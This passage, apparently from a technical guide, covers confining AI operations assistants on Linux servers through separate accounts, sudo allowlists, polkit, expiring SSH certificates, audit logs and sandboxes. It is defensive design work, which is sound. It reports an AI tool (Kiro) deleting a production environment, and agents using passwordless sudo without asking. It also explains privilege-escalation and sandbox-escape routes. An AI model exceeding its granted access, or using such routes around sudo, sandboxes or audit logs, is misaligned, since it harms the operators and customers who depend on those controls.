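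The child process can also use other credentials because it runs under the user's account. An SSH key agent is a background program that holds the user's unlocked keys and uses them to log in on request. An environment variable gives the agent's location, and the child can use the agent to log in to another server without reading the key. Cloud tokens and Kubernetes credentials are often in the user's home directory, where the child can read them.

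An assistant that runs on a laptop and works on web-3 over SSH has two chains of inheritance. On the laptop, it inherits from the shell in which the administrator started it. On web-3, the SSH server starts a new session with the IDs of the account there. This session does not inherit the laptop's open files or most of its environment variables, and it can use the laptop's key agent only if agent forwarding is on. With forwarding, a command on web-3 can use the administrator's keys to log in elsewhere for as long as the connection lasts, so the assistant's connection should have forwarding switched off.

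### How much of this the repair needs

Suppose Anna looks after all of her company's servers and starts the assistant on web-3 under her own account, with forwarding on.

| What Anna's account has | What a command could do with it | Needed to repair nginx? |
|---|---|---|
| Membership of `systemd-journal` | Read the system logs | Yes |
| Membership of `wheel` | Run any command as root through sudo | Only to delete old logs and restart nginx |
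| Membership of `docker` | Control the Docker service, which runs as root | No |
| Forwarded key agent | Log in to the company's other servers | No |
| Cloud token in her home directory | Delete stored files and backups | No |
| Database password in an environment variable | Read customers' data | No |

Membership in the `wheel` group amounts to root access on RHEL, because the standard sudo rules let members run any command. Sudo normally asks for a password, though it may skip the prompt if Anna entered hers a few minutes earlier. The `docker` group also gives its members root-level privileges, as Docker's documentation warns, because they can use a service that runs as root to start containers with access to the host's files. Members of the `disk` group can read and write the raw disk, where file permissions don't apply. An administrator who checks only the sudo rules before giving an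 account to an assistant would miss the `docker` and `disk` groups.

### Three designs

Let U be the invoking user's rights, T the rights the task needs, and S the rights of a service account, which belongs to a program instead of a person. A command can run with all of U, with only the rights in both U and T (U ∩ T), or with S.

Suppose Anna may read logs, delete old ones, restart nginx and restore backups, while Ben, a developer, may only read logs. The service account may read logs, delete old ones and restart nginx, which is exactly what the task needs.

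| Design | Rights of the command | If Anna asks | If Ben asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inheritance | U | Read, delete, restart, restore | Read |
| Intersection | U ∩ T | Read, delete, restart | Read |
| Service account | S | Read, delete, restart | Read, delete, restart |
| Service account, with a check of the user's rights | S ∩ U | Read, delete, restart | Read |

With a plain service account, Ben can delete logs by asking the assistant to do it, which makes the assistant a confused deputy. Checking Ben's own rights before each command prevents this and, in this example, gives the same result as the intersection. But the assistant's code has to make that check, because the kernel on web-3 applies only the service account's limits. If a programmer forgets the check in one tool, Ben gets all of S through that tool. With inheritance, the kernel applies Ben's limits to every command, so the tools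 don't need to check his rights themselves.

The check must also identify the user from their login, never from the conversation or a tool argument that the model fills in, because a message that Anna wants the logs deleted is not evidence that she does. The code should look up the user's current rights for each command, because a copy made during set-up would still list people who have since changed jobs.

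The intersection is the best of the three in theory, but ordinary Unix accounts offer no direct way to build it. The kernel checks which files Anna may write to, but it does not represent tasks, so a designer has to approximate T with a second account, a sandbox or a restricted credential.

### A service account that accepts any command

OSAPI, a service for managing Linux hosts, runs a background program on each host, which its documentation calls an agent, though it is not an AI agent. By default, every command runs under the account that started this program, so commands inherit root privileges if that account is root. OSAPI's *Agent Hardening* describes an optional mode in which the program runs as an ordinary user and calls sudo only for operations that change the host.

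Two functions, `command exec` and `command shell`, run any command with the program's rights if the caller has the `command:execute` permission. Someone with that permission but no account on web-3 could still run commands there with the service's rights.

Those rights can come close to root even when the program runs as an ordinary user. OSAPI's recommended configuration gives the program six Linux capabilities, which are separate parts of root's power. One of them lets a process write to files regardless of who owns them. The configuration makes the capabilities "ambient", which means Linux passes them on to the commands that the program starts. The documentation also describes attaching the capabilities to the program's own file, in which case Linux doesn't pass them on to ordinary commands. A free command therefore gets far more power under the recommended configuration. To manage Docker,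 the account also has to join the `docker` group.

An assistant that works through a service like this should use single-purpose functions, such as one that restarts a named service, instead of `command:execute`. If it needs to run arbitrary commands for diagnosis, the service should run them under a separate account that has no capabilities and belongs to no special groups.

### The case for the user's own account

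Red Hat describes its MCP server as working over SSH through the user's own account, under the same security restrictions. With this design, the assistant gets no authority that Anna lacks, and file permissions, sudo rules and password policies apply to it without extra work. When Anna leaves the company, closing her account also ends the assistant's access. Responsibility is fairly clear because Anna chose to run the assistant and the logs on web-3 record her name.

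Anna's account has to cover everything in her job. She needs the right to restore backups perhaps twice a year, but a command that the model proposes during an nginx repair also runs with that right. The company gave Anna broad rights because it trusted her judgement. Inheritance creates no new authority, but it extends those rights to commands that don't come from her judgement.

Red Hat's *Design considerations* warns that an agent on a local machine can potentially run any command its user can. It advises administrators to treat an agent as a person with its own role and to use service accounts with least privilege. It also advises against running an agent with more rights than its user has, for example through the setuid bit.

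The set-up steps for the MCP server partly follow this advice. They create a non-root account called `mcp` on the target machine, with its own SSH key. On web-3, such an account could neither restart nginx nor read the system logs until an administrator added those rights. If the administrator forgot one, the result would be an error rather than excess privileges that go unnoticed. The chapter's command for starting the server in a container also loads this separate key. However, its sample container configuration for the AI application loads the key from a file where SSH normally keeps a user's personal key. An administrator who copies that sample without changing the file name may let the server inherit their own privileges.

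### The Kiro outage

In December 2025, an AI tool working with an engineer's permissions was involved in an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS). The Financial Times reported it in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter, and The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* details that report. Engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI programming tool, change a system that customers use. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. The newspaper also reported that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions. Such changes would normally require a second person's approval, but the engineers didn't need it.

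Amazon rejected the report in a public reply, blaming "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It wrote that a misconfigured role had caused the disruption and that the same thing could happen with any developer tool or a manual action. The disruption was limited to one region and one service, AWS Cost Explorer, which lets customers track their cloud spending. No customer contacted Amazon about it. The company also told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". Its public reply doesn't mention the deletion or say how long the disruption lasted.

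Amazon and the newspaper also disagree about a second incident, which the newspaper linked to another tool, Amazon Q Developer. Amazon said it was entirely false that this incident affected AWS. GeekWire's *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report blaming AI coding tools* reports that a spokesperson later said the incident had happened elsewhere in the company.

The two accounts of the December outage are compatible. If Kiro had the engineer's permissions and the engineer's role was too broad, Kiro's permissions were too broad too. A person with the same role could have deleted the environment, as Amazon says, but most engineers who want to fix a cost-tracking tool would not start by deleting it. An overly broad role can therefore stay harmless for years until a program that behaves differently inherits it. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools,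 but it gave no figures. The PocketOS token also granted more access than its owner knew.

Kiro prompts for authorisation by default, but it is unclear from these accounts whether the engineer approved the deletion or had changed that setting. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems. A second person's judgement is useful, but a narrower role would have made the deletion impossible even if the reviewer had missed the problem.

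### Agent accounts in Windows

Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) describes a preview in which agents such as Copilot Actions, which operates a user's apps and files, run under a separate account. Under Microsoft's rules, which add a time limit to the intersection design, an agent's rights must never exceed those of the user who started it and should be "granular, specific and time bound".

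The preview was less fine-grained than the rule. At first, turning on the feature gave agents access to six personal folders, including Documents and Desktop. Later builds ask for consent. The user can allow each agent access always, never, or only after a prompt, but the choice covers all six folders together. Agents can also open any folder that every signed-in user can open. Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* compares sharing a file with an agent to sharing it with a relative or co-worker who uses the same computer. Windows has had access lists for that purpose for decades, so agent accounts don't need a new permission system.

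The current version is Microsoft Execution Containers, which became generally available on 7 October 2026, according to Exame's *Microsoft traz novas ferramentas de IA para o Windows* (2026). Only some of its container types give the agent a separate account. According to Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026), agents in session containers run under distinct user accounts and cannot access the user's desktop or clipboard. Process containers are lighter and suit short jobs such as running generated code.

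Working out which rights a task needs is still the hard part, and the product has two modes that help. According to Clubic's *Microsoft veut empêcher les agents IA de faire n'importe quoi*, learning mode blocks and records any operation the rules don't allow, while permissive mode records the same operations but lets them through. For a repair assistant, learning mode is the safer way to find missing rights, because it would block an unexpected deletion.

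Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* describes another design, in which the agent stays in the user's session and Windows can tag its processes. The tags help an investigator tell the agent's actions from the user's, but containers and access filters are needed to limit the agent's rights.

On web-3, an administrator can get most of the benefit of a session container by creating an ordinary Linux account for the assistant. If Anna and Ben both use that account, the assistant still has to check each person's rights.

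### Credentials that expire

A separate account keeps its rights even when nobody has asked for a repair. Short-lived credentials limit the assistant's use of those rights to the time of the task, and OpenSSH, the usual SSH software on Linux, supports certificates for this. The company runs a signing service that web-3 trusts instead of placing a permanent key on web-3. When Anna sends her request, the service confirms who she is and signs a certificate that lets the assistant log in to one account for a limited time. The certificate can also restrict the login to one program and to connections from one address.

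The assistant's rights change when the task moves from diagnosis to repair. For the nginx request, the first certificate might last 30 minutes and give access to a read-only account. After Anna approves the repair plan, the service signs a second certificate, valid for five minutes, for an account that can delete old nginx logs and restart nginx.

Cloud providers offer something similar. On AWS, a program that requests a temporary session for a role can attach a further policy, and the session gets only the rights that both the role and the policy allow. A narrow policy therefore limits the damage if the role is too broad.

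The signing service can now grant access to every server, so it needs the most careful protection. The model should have no tool for requesting certificates, because if it could renew them at any time, the time limit would do little to restrict its access.

Expiry and revocation also may not affect sessions and processes that are already running. The SSH server checks a certificate when the assistant logs in, so an open session continues after the certificate has expired. This allows a half-finished package installation to complete, but it also allows a malfunctioning assistant to keep running commands. Similarly, removing an account from a group doesn't affect its running processes, because they keep the group IDs they started with. Saltzer and Schroeder warned designers about relying on the remembered results of earlier checks.

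To revoke access on web-3, an administrator therefore has to block new logins, end the open sessions, and stop the remaining processes and scheduled jobs. This is much easier if the assistant has its own account. The administrator can stop everything running under that account, and nginx keeps running because the system's service manager started it. If the assistant runs as Anna, doing so also stops Anna's own processes.

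The company should also remove accounts it no longer uses. Microsoft says a known fault in its preview leaves management profiles for agent accounts on the computer after the agent has finished.

### Records that name the person, the assistant and the command

After a bad deletion, an investigator needs to know who made the request, which program acted on it and exactly what ran. Linux's audit system can record each command with its arguments. It also gives every login an ID that child processes inherit and sudo doesn't change. If Anna restarts nginx through sudo, the record lists root as the acting user and Anna as the person who logged in.

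The login ID is less informative when an assistant runs the commands. If the assistant uses Anna's account, the record looks the same whether Anna typed the command or the model proposed it. If a whole team uses the `mcp` account, the record shows only `mcp`. A background service that starts with the machine, such as OSAPI's program, normally has no login ID. SSH certificates help because the signing service can write Anna's name and a request number into the certificate, and the SSH server on web-3 logs that text when the assistant connects.

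The assistant should also keep its own record of each command, for example:

```text
time       2026-10-12 02:14:07 UTC
request    r-4812
person     anna (from her company login)
assistant  ops-assistant 3.2
host       web-3, account assistant-repair
command    ["systemctl", "restart", "nginx"]
approval   anna, 02:13:51 UTC
result     exit status 0
```

The request number links this entry to the SSH log on web-3, and the SSH session links it to the audit records there. If the audit records contain a command that the assistant's log lacks, the assistant has acted outside its normal path, which a reviewer can detect only by comparing the two.

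The log's location matters as much as its contents. Red Hat's container examples put the MCP server's log in the user's home directory, where any process running under that user's account can edit it. Red Hat also notes that commands run in a local terminal usually leave a limited trail unless someone records the session or sets strict audit rules. It recommends Linux's audit system for a detailed trail.

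Windows also has gaps. Microsoft's principles call for a tamper-evident log, and in June 2026 the company wrote that Windows attributes all activity in a container to the agent's identity. But Exame reports that the October release did not include the company-wide identity controls that separate an agent's activity from an employee's. Clubic reports that activity reports are available only for process containers, while the separate account comes with session containers. A company that chooses session containers therefore has to rely on other Windows logs.

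On web-3, both the audit system and the assistant should immediately send each entry to a log server where the assistant's accounts can add entries but not change or delete them. Access to that server should also be restricted, because commands sometimes contain passwords, which a complete log will include.

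## Sudo allowlists

The repair account on web-3 cannot restart nginx or delete old logs until an administrator grants it those rights, usually through sudo. Sudo checks each request against its rules file, sudoers, and either refuses it or runs the command, normally as root. A rule that is slightly too broad can therefore give the account full control of the machine.

### How sudo matches a request

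According to the sudo manual, a rule has the structure "who where = (as_whom) what". This one lets the account restart nginx:

```text
assistant-repair  web-3 = (root) NOPASSWD: /usr/bin/systemctl restart nginx.service
```

| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `assistant-repair` | The account that runs sudo |
| `web-3` | The host where the rule applies, so that several machines can share one file |
| `(root)` | The account that the command runs under |
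| `NOPASSWD:` | No password for this command or for later ones in the same list |
| `/usr/bin/systemctl` | The program's full path |
| `restart nginx.service` | The arguments, which must match |

Sudo refuses any request that no rule covers, following Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults. But a rule that gives only a program's path permits any arguments, unless an empty pair of quotation marks (`""`) follows the path to forbid them. If an administrator wants the assistant to test the nginx configuration but writes `/usr/sbin/nginx` instead of `/usr/sbin/nginx -t`, the assistant can also start nginx as root with any configuration file it chooses.

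When several rules match, sudo applies the last one, even if an earlier one is more specific. Claude Code and Codex apply the strictest matching rule, so an administrator can't carry rules over from them without checking the order. The order also depends on file names, because sudo reads the files in `/etc/sudoers.d` alphabetically, which puts `1_limits` after `10_assistant`. Sudo skips any file with a dot in its name, so an account keeps any rights that `limits.conf` was meant to remove. A typing error can also leave those rights in place, because by default sudo ignores the rest of a faulty line and continues. The editing program `visudo` catches syntax errors but not rules in the wrong order.

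### Wildcards, exclusions and digests

Sudo joins a command's arguments into a single string before comparing them with a rule. A `*` in the rule's arguments matches spaces and slashes, though a `*` in the program's path does not match a slash. If an administrator writes `/usr/bin/rm /var/log/nginx/*.gz` to permit the deletion of compressed logs, the argument string only has to start with `/var/log/nginx/` and end in `.gz`. The rule therefore also permits deleting several files at once and files elsewhere on the disk. In a shell, the same pattern matches only files in that directory.

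Since version 1.9.10, sudo also accepts regular expressions, which describe text more precisely:

```text
/usr/bin/rm ^/var/log/nginx/(access|error)[.]log-[0-9]{8}[.]gz$
```

This rule permits one file per call, and the name must contain an eight-digit date, as rotated logs on RHEL normally do. An expression with `.*` in the middle would allow as much as the wildcard.

Some administrators allow every command except a few dangerous programs, which they exclude with an exclamation mark. According to the manual, such exclusions are "advisory at best", because a user who may run everything else can run the same program under another name. Deny rules in the policy layer have the same weakness, but bypassing an exclusion here gives the user root access.

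A rule can also include a digest, a hash of the program file, so that it applies only while the file matches. The manual's example is a backup script in a directory that the operator can write to. A digest suits a script that rarely changes, but every update to `systemctl` would disable its rule. The digest covers only the program file, not the configuration or other programs it uses. An account that can write to the program file may also be able to replace it after sudo checks the hash and before the command starts.

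### What the root command inherits and starts

By default, sudo gives the command a new, minimal environment, so the root command doesn't receive the API keys in Anna's environment variables or variables that could change what it does. Sudo also closes every inherited file except standard input, output and error. An administrator can weaken the environment reset by listing variables to keep. A rule for `ALL` also weakens it, because it lets the caller keep or set any variable unless the rule forbids that.

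Sudo's ordinary rules no longer apply to a command once it has started, so a permitted program that can start a shell gives the caller a root shell. Pagers, which display long output one screen at a time, are an easily overlooked example because `systemctl status` and `journalctl` may open one in a terminal. The `NOEXEC` tag stops a command from starting other programs, and `INTERCEPT` makes sudo check each program the command starts against the same rules.

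`NOEXEC` would break a package installation, which has to start other programs. `INTERCEPT` cannot restrict commands built into a shell or the files that a root shell reads and writes, and some programs don't work with it. Neither tag restricts nginx after a restart, because `systemctl` only sends a request to the service manager, which then starts nginx.

Sudo logs both permitted and refused commands, but by default it runs a command even if it cannot write to its log file or the audit log. An administrator who wants a record of every root command has to change those defaults. The `log_subcmds` setting also records the programs that a command starts, but it has the same limits as `INTERCEPT`.

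Any command that sudo refuses on web-3 should trigger an alert. Each refusal means either that the policy layer allowed a command that sudo did not, or that someone bypassed the policy layer. Sudo normally sends mail only when the account has no rules, so the alert is best set up on the log server.

### Passwordless rules and cached authentication

Sudo normally asks users for their own password. This confirms that Anna is at the keyboard, though not that she has read the command.

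After Anna enters her password, sudo accepts further commands without it for five minutes, and each use renews the period. This exemption normally applies to one terminal session. If the assistant's commands run in that session, they can run as root without anyone entering the password again. Without a terminal, the exemption applies to commands with the same parent process, which may be the assistant itself. Setting `timestamp_timeout=0` makes sudo ask for the password every time.

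`NOPASSWD` lets a command run through sudo without a password. Jha and colleagues' agents found and used this kind of access without asking. An assistant that works at night still needs it, because the alternative is to store a password where the assistant can read it. Sudo also doesn't check for approvals in the policy layer, and any process under the repair account can call it directly. An administrator should therefore assume, when writing each passwordless rule, that the model could run the command at any time. The worst result of allowing `systemctl restart nginx.service` is a website that keeps going down, whereas allowing `rm` with a wildcard could empty the disk.

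Original sudo can also give a rule an end date with `NOTAFTER`. This is useful for granting access for a single repair, although someone with root access has to add the rule each time.

### Reviewing OSAPI's rules

OSAPI, the host management service described earlier, publishes a sudoers file for the account its agent runs under. The file has 24 rules, all of which let the account run commands as root without a password. The table leaves out the program paths.

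| Permitted command | What else the rule allows | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `systemctl daemon-reload` | Nothing | Narrow |
| `sysctl --system` | Nothing | Narrow |
| `chronyc reload sources` | Nothing | Narrow |
| `apt-get update` | Nothing | Narrow |
| `update-ca-certificates` | Any options, since the rule lists no arguments | Narrow if `""` follows the path |
| `systemctl start *`, `stop *`, `restart *`, `disable *` | Any service, or several at once, including the firewall and SSH | Too wide |
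| `timedatectl set-timezone *` | Extra options after the time zone | Too wide |
| `hostnamectl set-hostname *` | Any name, which can change which host-specific sudo rules apply | Too wide |
| `userdel *`, `groupadd *`, `groupdel *` | Removing any person's account, or adding and removing any group | Too wide |
| `shutdown *` | Cancelling a shutdown that someone else has planned | Too wide |
| `systemctl enable *` | Adding a service definition from outside the system directories | In effect root |
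| `sysctl -p *` | Loading kernel settings from any file | In effect root |
| `useradd *`, `usermod *`, `gpasswd *` | Putting any account in an administrators' group | In effect root |
| `chown *` | Taking ownership of any file | In effect root |
| `apt-get install *`, `apt-get remove *` | Installing any package | In effect root |
| `sh -c echo *` | Giving a root shell more to do after `echo` | In effect root |

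Even the first four rules are only as safe as the files their commands read, such as the service definitions that `systemctl daemon-reload` loads.

The ten rules in the middle group don't normally give root access, but they can do a lot of damage. A model that confuses two service names can stop the SSH server and lock everyone out. Two of these rules are borderline. Systemd, the service manager on most Linux systems, includes a debugging service that opens a root shell on the machine's console, so `start *` is close to root for anyone who can reach the console. `groupadd` can give a new group the same number as an existing one, and the kernel checks only the number.

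The last nine rules effectively grant root access through the programs' normal functions. A service definition specifies a program and the account it runs under, which can be root. Some kernel settings specify a program that the kernel starts as root. A file's owner can change it, and programs running as root rely on many files. Package installation scripts also run as root. `apt-get remove` is included because, according to apt-get's manual, a plus sign after a package's name makes the command install that package instead.

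The `sh` rule exists so that OSAPI can set passwords by piping them from `echo` to `chpasswd`, the program that changes them. The rule fixes only the start of a line that a root shell will interpret, and earlier sections showed why that restricts very little. New passwords probably also end up in sudo's log, because they are part of the command and sudo logs commands with their arguments.

These rules serve OSAPI functions whose code chooses the arguments, so a function for restarting services would never call `chown`. The wide rules would matter less if only those functions could use sudo, but OSAPI's two functions for free-form commands run under the same account, and sudo can't distinguish them from the others. The file still helps against accidents, because a mistaken `rm` without `sudo` runs without root privileges, but it does little against a model following a stranger's instructions.

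### Rules for web-3

The nginx repair needs three of root's powers, and none of the rules for them needs a wildcard:

```text
Cmnd_Alias NGINX_REPAIR = /usr/sbin/nginx -t, \
                          /usr/bin/systemctl restart nginx.service, \
                          /usr/local/libexec/delete-nginx-log

assistant-repair  web-3 = (root) NOPASSWD: NGINX_REPAIR
```

The third program is a helper, a small script that root owns and that does one job. Its rule lists no arguments because the helper checks them itself:

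```text
delete-nginx-log(arguments):
    if there is not exactly one argument:
        refuse
    if it is not "access" or "error", then ".log-", eight digits and ".gz":
        refuse
    look up that name in /var/log/nginx only
    if it is a link or not an ordinary file:
        refuse
    if it is less than 30 days old:
        refuse
    delete it and log its name and size
```

The caller supplies a name instead of a path, so it can't point to another directory. The helper can also check a file's age, which a sudoers rule can't do. If younger logs fill the disk, the assistant has to stop and ask. The helper is more code to review and maintain than the regular expression above, but a tester can run it with a hundred bad names before it goes into use.

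systems-manager's *Secure Sudo Wrapper Architecture & Threat Model* describes a more general helper for AI agents. It accepts an action and the name of a service or package, then checks the name against a fixed list of seven services and 11 packages. It runs commands without a shell, with a fixed search path and with the pager off. Its developers explicitly rejected rules such as `systemctl start *`, which OSAPI uses.

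The documented installation undoes part of this by putting the helper in the user's `~/.local/bin` or in a Python environment and pointing the sudoers rule there. Unless the administrator changes the ownership, any process running under the user's account can probably replace the helper, and sudo would run the replacement as root. A digest in the rule would protect the script but not the Python modules it loads. For web-3, root has to own the helper, every directory above it and everything it loads, and no other account may have write access to them.

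The fixed list is also the same for every task, so during an nginx repair the assistant could still stop SSH or Fail2ban, a program that blocks repeated failed logins. Using a separate helper for each job avoids this.

### Polkit, systemd units and capabilities

Sudo runs the whole `systemctl` program as root just to deliver one request. Polkit, a Linux service that decides whether a user may perform a particular action, makes this unnecessary. The assistant runs `systemctl` under its ordinary account, and the service manager asks polkit whether that account may restart that service. A polkit rule for web-3 looks like this:

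```javascript
polkit.addRule(function(action, subject) {
    if (action.id == "org.freedesktop.systemd1.manage-units" &&
        subject.user == "assistant-repair" &&
        action.lookup("unit") == "nginx.service" &&
        action.lookup("verb") == "restart") {
        return polkit.Result.YES;
    }
});
```

The polkit rule compares the service and the action as separate values, which avoids the problems with joined arguments. It also works in a process that the kernel bars from gaining new privileges, where sudo fails. But polkit only helps with programs that consult it, which excludes `rm`.

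A systemd unit, the file that defines a service or job, can do the deletion. The administrator writes a unit that removes compressed nginx logs older than 30 days, then adds a second polkit rule that lets the assistant start it. The assistant supplies no arguments, and the job inherits nothing from the assistant's process because the service manager starts it. For web-3, this is probably better than sudo if the clean-up is always the same, but the helper is better if the administrator wants to approve individual files.

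OSAPI offers the six Linux capabilities mentioned earlier as an alternative to sudo for access to files.

| Capability | What a process with it can do | How close to root |
|---|---|---|
| `CAP_DAC_OVERRIDE` | Write to any file | In effect root |
| `CAP_CHOWN` | Change any file's owner | In effect root |
| `CAP_FOWNER` | Change any file's permissions | In effect root |
| `CAP_DAC_READ_SEARCH` | Read any file, including private keys and password hashes | Often leads to root |
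| `CAP_NET_ADMIN` | Change the firewall, routes and network interfaces | Not root, but can redirect traffic |
| `CAP_KILL` | Stop any process | Not root, but can stop the audit service |

The first three lead to root because they let a process change files that root's programs rely on. Several capabilities missing from OSAPI's list are just as powerful, including `CAP_SETUID`, which lets a process switch to any account, and `CAP_SYS_ADMIN`, which covers many administrative operations. A capability also can't be limited to one directory. An assistant that needs to delete nginx logs would get `CAP_DAC_OVERRIDE` for the whole disk, so a helper is a better choice than capabilities for this repair.

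### Testing what sudo refuses

OSAPI checks its set-up each time it starts in least-privilege mode. For each program in its list, it uses sudo to run either the program with `--version` or `which` with the program's name, with sudo set to fail instead of prompting for a password. OSAPI then reads its own capabilities from the kernel. If anything is missing, it logs the problem and exits before accepting any jobs.

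The sudo check doesn't seem to fit the published rules. The file has rules such as `systemctl start *`, but none that matches `systemctl --version`. The same applies to at least seven of the 16 programs, although OSAPI's sample output shows most of them passing. If the check fails, an administrator could easily make it pass by shortening the rule to `/usr/bin/systemctl`, which permits every `systemctl` command.

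A check like this would also pass if the account could run anything as root, because it only tests whether permitted commands work. The capability check likewise looks for missing capabilities, not for extra ones. To find excess rights, a tester has to try commands that sudo should refuse. `sudo -l` followed by a command reports whether the rules permit it without running it, and root can ask on behalf of another account with `-U`. For web-3, the test might include these cases:

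| Request from `assistant-repair` | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Restart `nginx.service` | Sudo permits it |
| Restart `nginx.service` and `sshd.service` in one command | Sudo refuses |
| Stop `nginx.service` | Sudo refuses |
| Run `nginx` without `-t` | Sudo refuses |
| Run `rm` on an old nginx log | Sudo refuses |
| Run the helper on today's log | Sudo permits it, and the helper refuses |

The tester has to actually run the last case, on a test machine, because `sudo -l` never starts the helper. No list of refusals can be complete, so someone should also read the full output of `sudo -l -U assistant-repair`. It includes rights the account gets through its groups, which a test of the new rules alone would miss.

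### Flaws in sudo and the move to sudo-rs

A flaw in sudo itself can defeat well-written rules. Version 1.9.17p1, released in June 2025, fixed two such flaws. CVE-2025-32463, in the option that runs a command under a different root directory, let any local account become root in versions 1.9.14 to 1.9.17, even one with no sudo rules. The current manual describes support for setting the root directory as deprecated. CVE-2025-32462 let a user apply a rule for one host on another. A company that shares one sudoers file between web-1, web-2 and web-3 relies on sudo to check which host each rule applies to.

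A third flaw followed in 2026. Sudo gives up its root rights before sending mail, but Debian's *CVE-2026-35535* explains that it carried on even if that step failed. Debian fixed this in a package still numbered 1.9.13p3, so comparing version numbers with the sudo project's can give the wrong answer about whether a system has the fix. The administrator has to check the distribution's own notices.

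Sudo-rs is a rewrite of sudo in Rust, a language that prevents most memory errors. *Three years of Rusty sudo* (Schoolderman, 2026), written for the foundation that maintains sudo-rs, reports that it became the default in Ubuntu's long-term release in April 2026. Debian added version 0.2.14 to its testing release in July (Debian, *News for package rust-sudo-rs*). Schoolderman writes that the project has had no memory safety bugs to fix so far. He gives more weight to leaving features out, and says that sudo's three most recent advisories didn't affect sudo-rs because it lacks the affected features.

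Sudo-rs has also had flaws, though the project rated none of them as high severity. Ubuntu's *USN-7867-1* describes two from 2025. One could reveal a partly typed password after a timeout. The other could, in certain configurations, let a local attacker bypass authentication through the files that record cached authentication.

The two programs read the same kind of rules file but differ in ways that affect an assistant. The table draws on sudo-rs' *SUDOERS(5)*, sudo-rs' *Changelog* (2026) and Ubuntu's *System utility replacements*.

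| | Original sudo | sudo-rs |
|---|---|---|
| Time before it asks for a password again | 5 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Wildcards in arguments | Anywhere | None before 0.2.13; since then, only a separate `*` at the end |
| Regular expressions | Since 1.9.10 | No |
| Environment reset | On by default | Always on |
| Session recording, remote logging, mail | Yes | No |

The sudo-rs developers banned wildcards in arguments because they usually indicated a faulty configuration. Ubuntu user pabouk objected in the bug report *Merge from upstream "Add error messages on wildcards"* (2026) that the ban can make systems less secure, because an administrator who can't write `systemctl restart *` may permit all of `systemctl` instead. Both arguments are reasonable. Version 0.2.13 is a compromise that allows the most common form of wildcard again, which also permits the overly broad rules in OSAPI's file.

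The three rules for web-3 contain no wildcards or regular expressions, so they should work with both original sudo and sudo-rs. On Ubuntu, the administrator has to use the audit system or the assistant's own log for the records that sudo-rs doesn't keep. Installing original sudo alongside sudo-rs to get one missing feature is a poor solution, since a flaw in either program could then give an attacker root.

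## Sandboxes and reversible actions

A sudo rule limits what a command can do as root. But the command can still read every file its account can read, connect to other machines and overwrite the account's own files. A sandbox restricts these actions too.

### How Linux confines a process

Linux offers four main mechanisms for building a sandbox, and a confined process passes all of them on to its children.

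| Mechanism | What it does | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Landlock | Limits a process to listed files and directories | Everything on the list |
| seccomp | Filters system calls, the requests a program makes to the kernel | It can't read file names, so it can't tell one deletion from another |
| Namespaces | Give a process its own view of files, processes, the network and user IDs | The process still uses the host's kernel |
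| `no_new_privs` | Stops a process from gaining rights by starting a program such as sudo | The rights the process already has |

Landlock has been part of Linux since kernel 5.13 and doesn't require root, according to *Inside the Codex Sandbox* (2026). A running process can tighten its own Landlock rules but never loosen them.

An unprivileged process has to set `no_new_privs` before it can install Landlock rules or a seccomp filter. Otherwise, a user could start sudo under a filter that blocks the system call for giving up root, and sudo might continue as root. The mail flaw that Debian fixed in 2026 was of this kind.

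The policy layer loses control of a command once it starts, but a sandbox's limits still apply because the processes the command starts inherit them. A Python script that deletes files is subject to the same limits as `rm`. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* recommends operating-system limits for this reason.

### One command in the Codex sandbox

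Suppose an administrator runs Codex on web-3 in `~/site`, which holds a copy of the nginx configuration. The model proposes deleting an old log. In the usual mode, `workspace-write`, commands may change files only in the working directory and in temporary directories such as `/tmp`.

Codex passes the command to a helper program, documented in OpenAI's *codex-linux-sandbox*. The helper calls bubblewrap (`bwrap`), a small program that creates namespaces and starts a command inside them. The call looks roughly like this, adapted from *Codex CLI Sandbox Internals* (2026):

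```text
bwrap --ro-bind / /                        whole disk, read-only
      --bind ~/site ~/site                 workspace, writable
      --ro-bind ~/site/.git ~/site/.git    read-only again
      --unshare-user --unshare-pid         own user IDs and processes
      --unshare-net                        no network
      --die-with-parent                    stop if Codex exits
      -- rm /var/log/nginx/access.log-20260801.gz
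```

The helper also sets `no_new_privs` and adds a seccomp filter for network calls. The `rm` command then fails because the log directory is read-only. Codex can ask the administrator, or its automatic reviewer, for permission to run the command outside the sandbox.

The `.git`, `.agents` and `.codex` directories stay read-only even inside the workspace. They can contain settings and scripts that other programs later run outside the sandbox. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says Codex protects `.codex` and `.agents` if they exist, while the helper's documentation says the helper also blocks the creation of missing protected paths. A tester can try to create `.codex` in an empty workspace to check whether missing directories are protected.

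Reading is much less restricted. By default, a sandboxed command can read any file its account can read, including private keys. An administrator can hide files by pattern, such as `**/*.env`. The helper looks up the matching files before the command starts, so that command can still read any matching file created later. If the search fails, the helper rightly stops without building the sandbox.

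Network access is off by default. Turning it on gives commands unrestricted access unless the administrator also enables a proxy, which allows only listed domains and blocks private addresses. A deny rule overrides an allow rule. OpenAI warns that the proxy's address check can't fully prevent an attacker who controls an allowed domain's DNS records from pointing it to a private address. OpenAI requires its own employees to get approval for unfamiliar domains and doesn't let them turn the sandbox off.

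Turning off a sandbox's network access doesn't keep a command's output from the model, so running `cat` on a private key there can still disclose the key.

Bubblewrap also shares the host's kernel with the command, so a kernel flaw could let the command escape. NVIDIA recommends virtual machines, which have their own kernels, to reduce this risk.

### Why server repair strains this design

A programming assistant can do most of its work in one directory, but the repair on web-3 changes things outside any workspace. If the operations assistant leaves the sandbox for every repair, the sandbox protects only the diagnosis, which is the less risky half of the job.

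Adding `/var/log/nginx` to the writable directories doesn't let the assistant write there, because root still owns the directory. The assistant would need sudo, but `no_new_privs` prevents sudo from becoming root, even for a single carefully written sudo rule.

A sandbox on the administrator's laptop doesn't confine commands on web-3, because the SSH server there starts them. NVIDIA also notes that many products sandbox only shell commands and start local MCP servers outside the sandbox.

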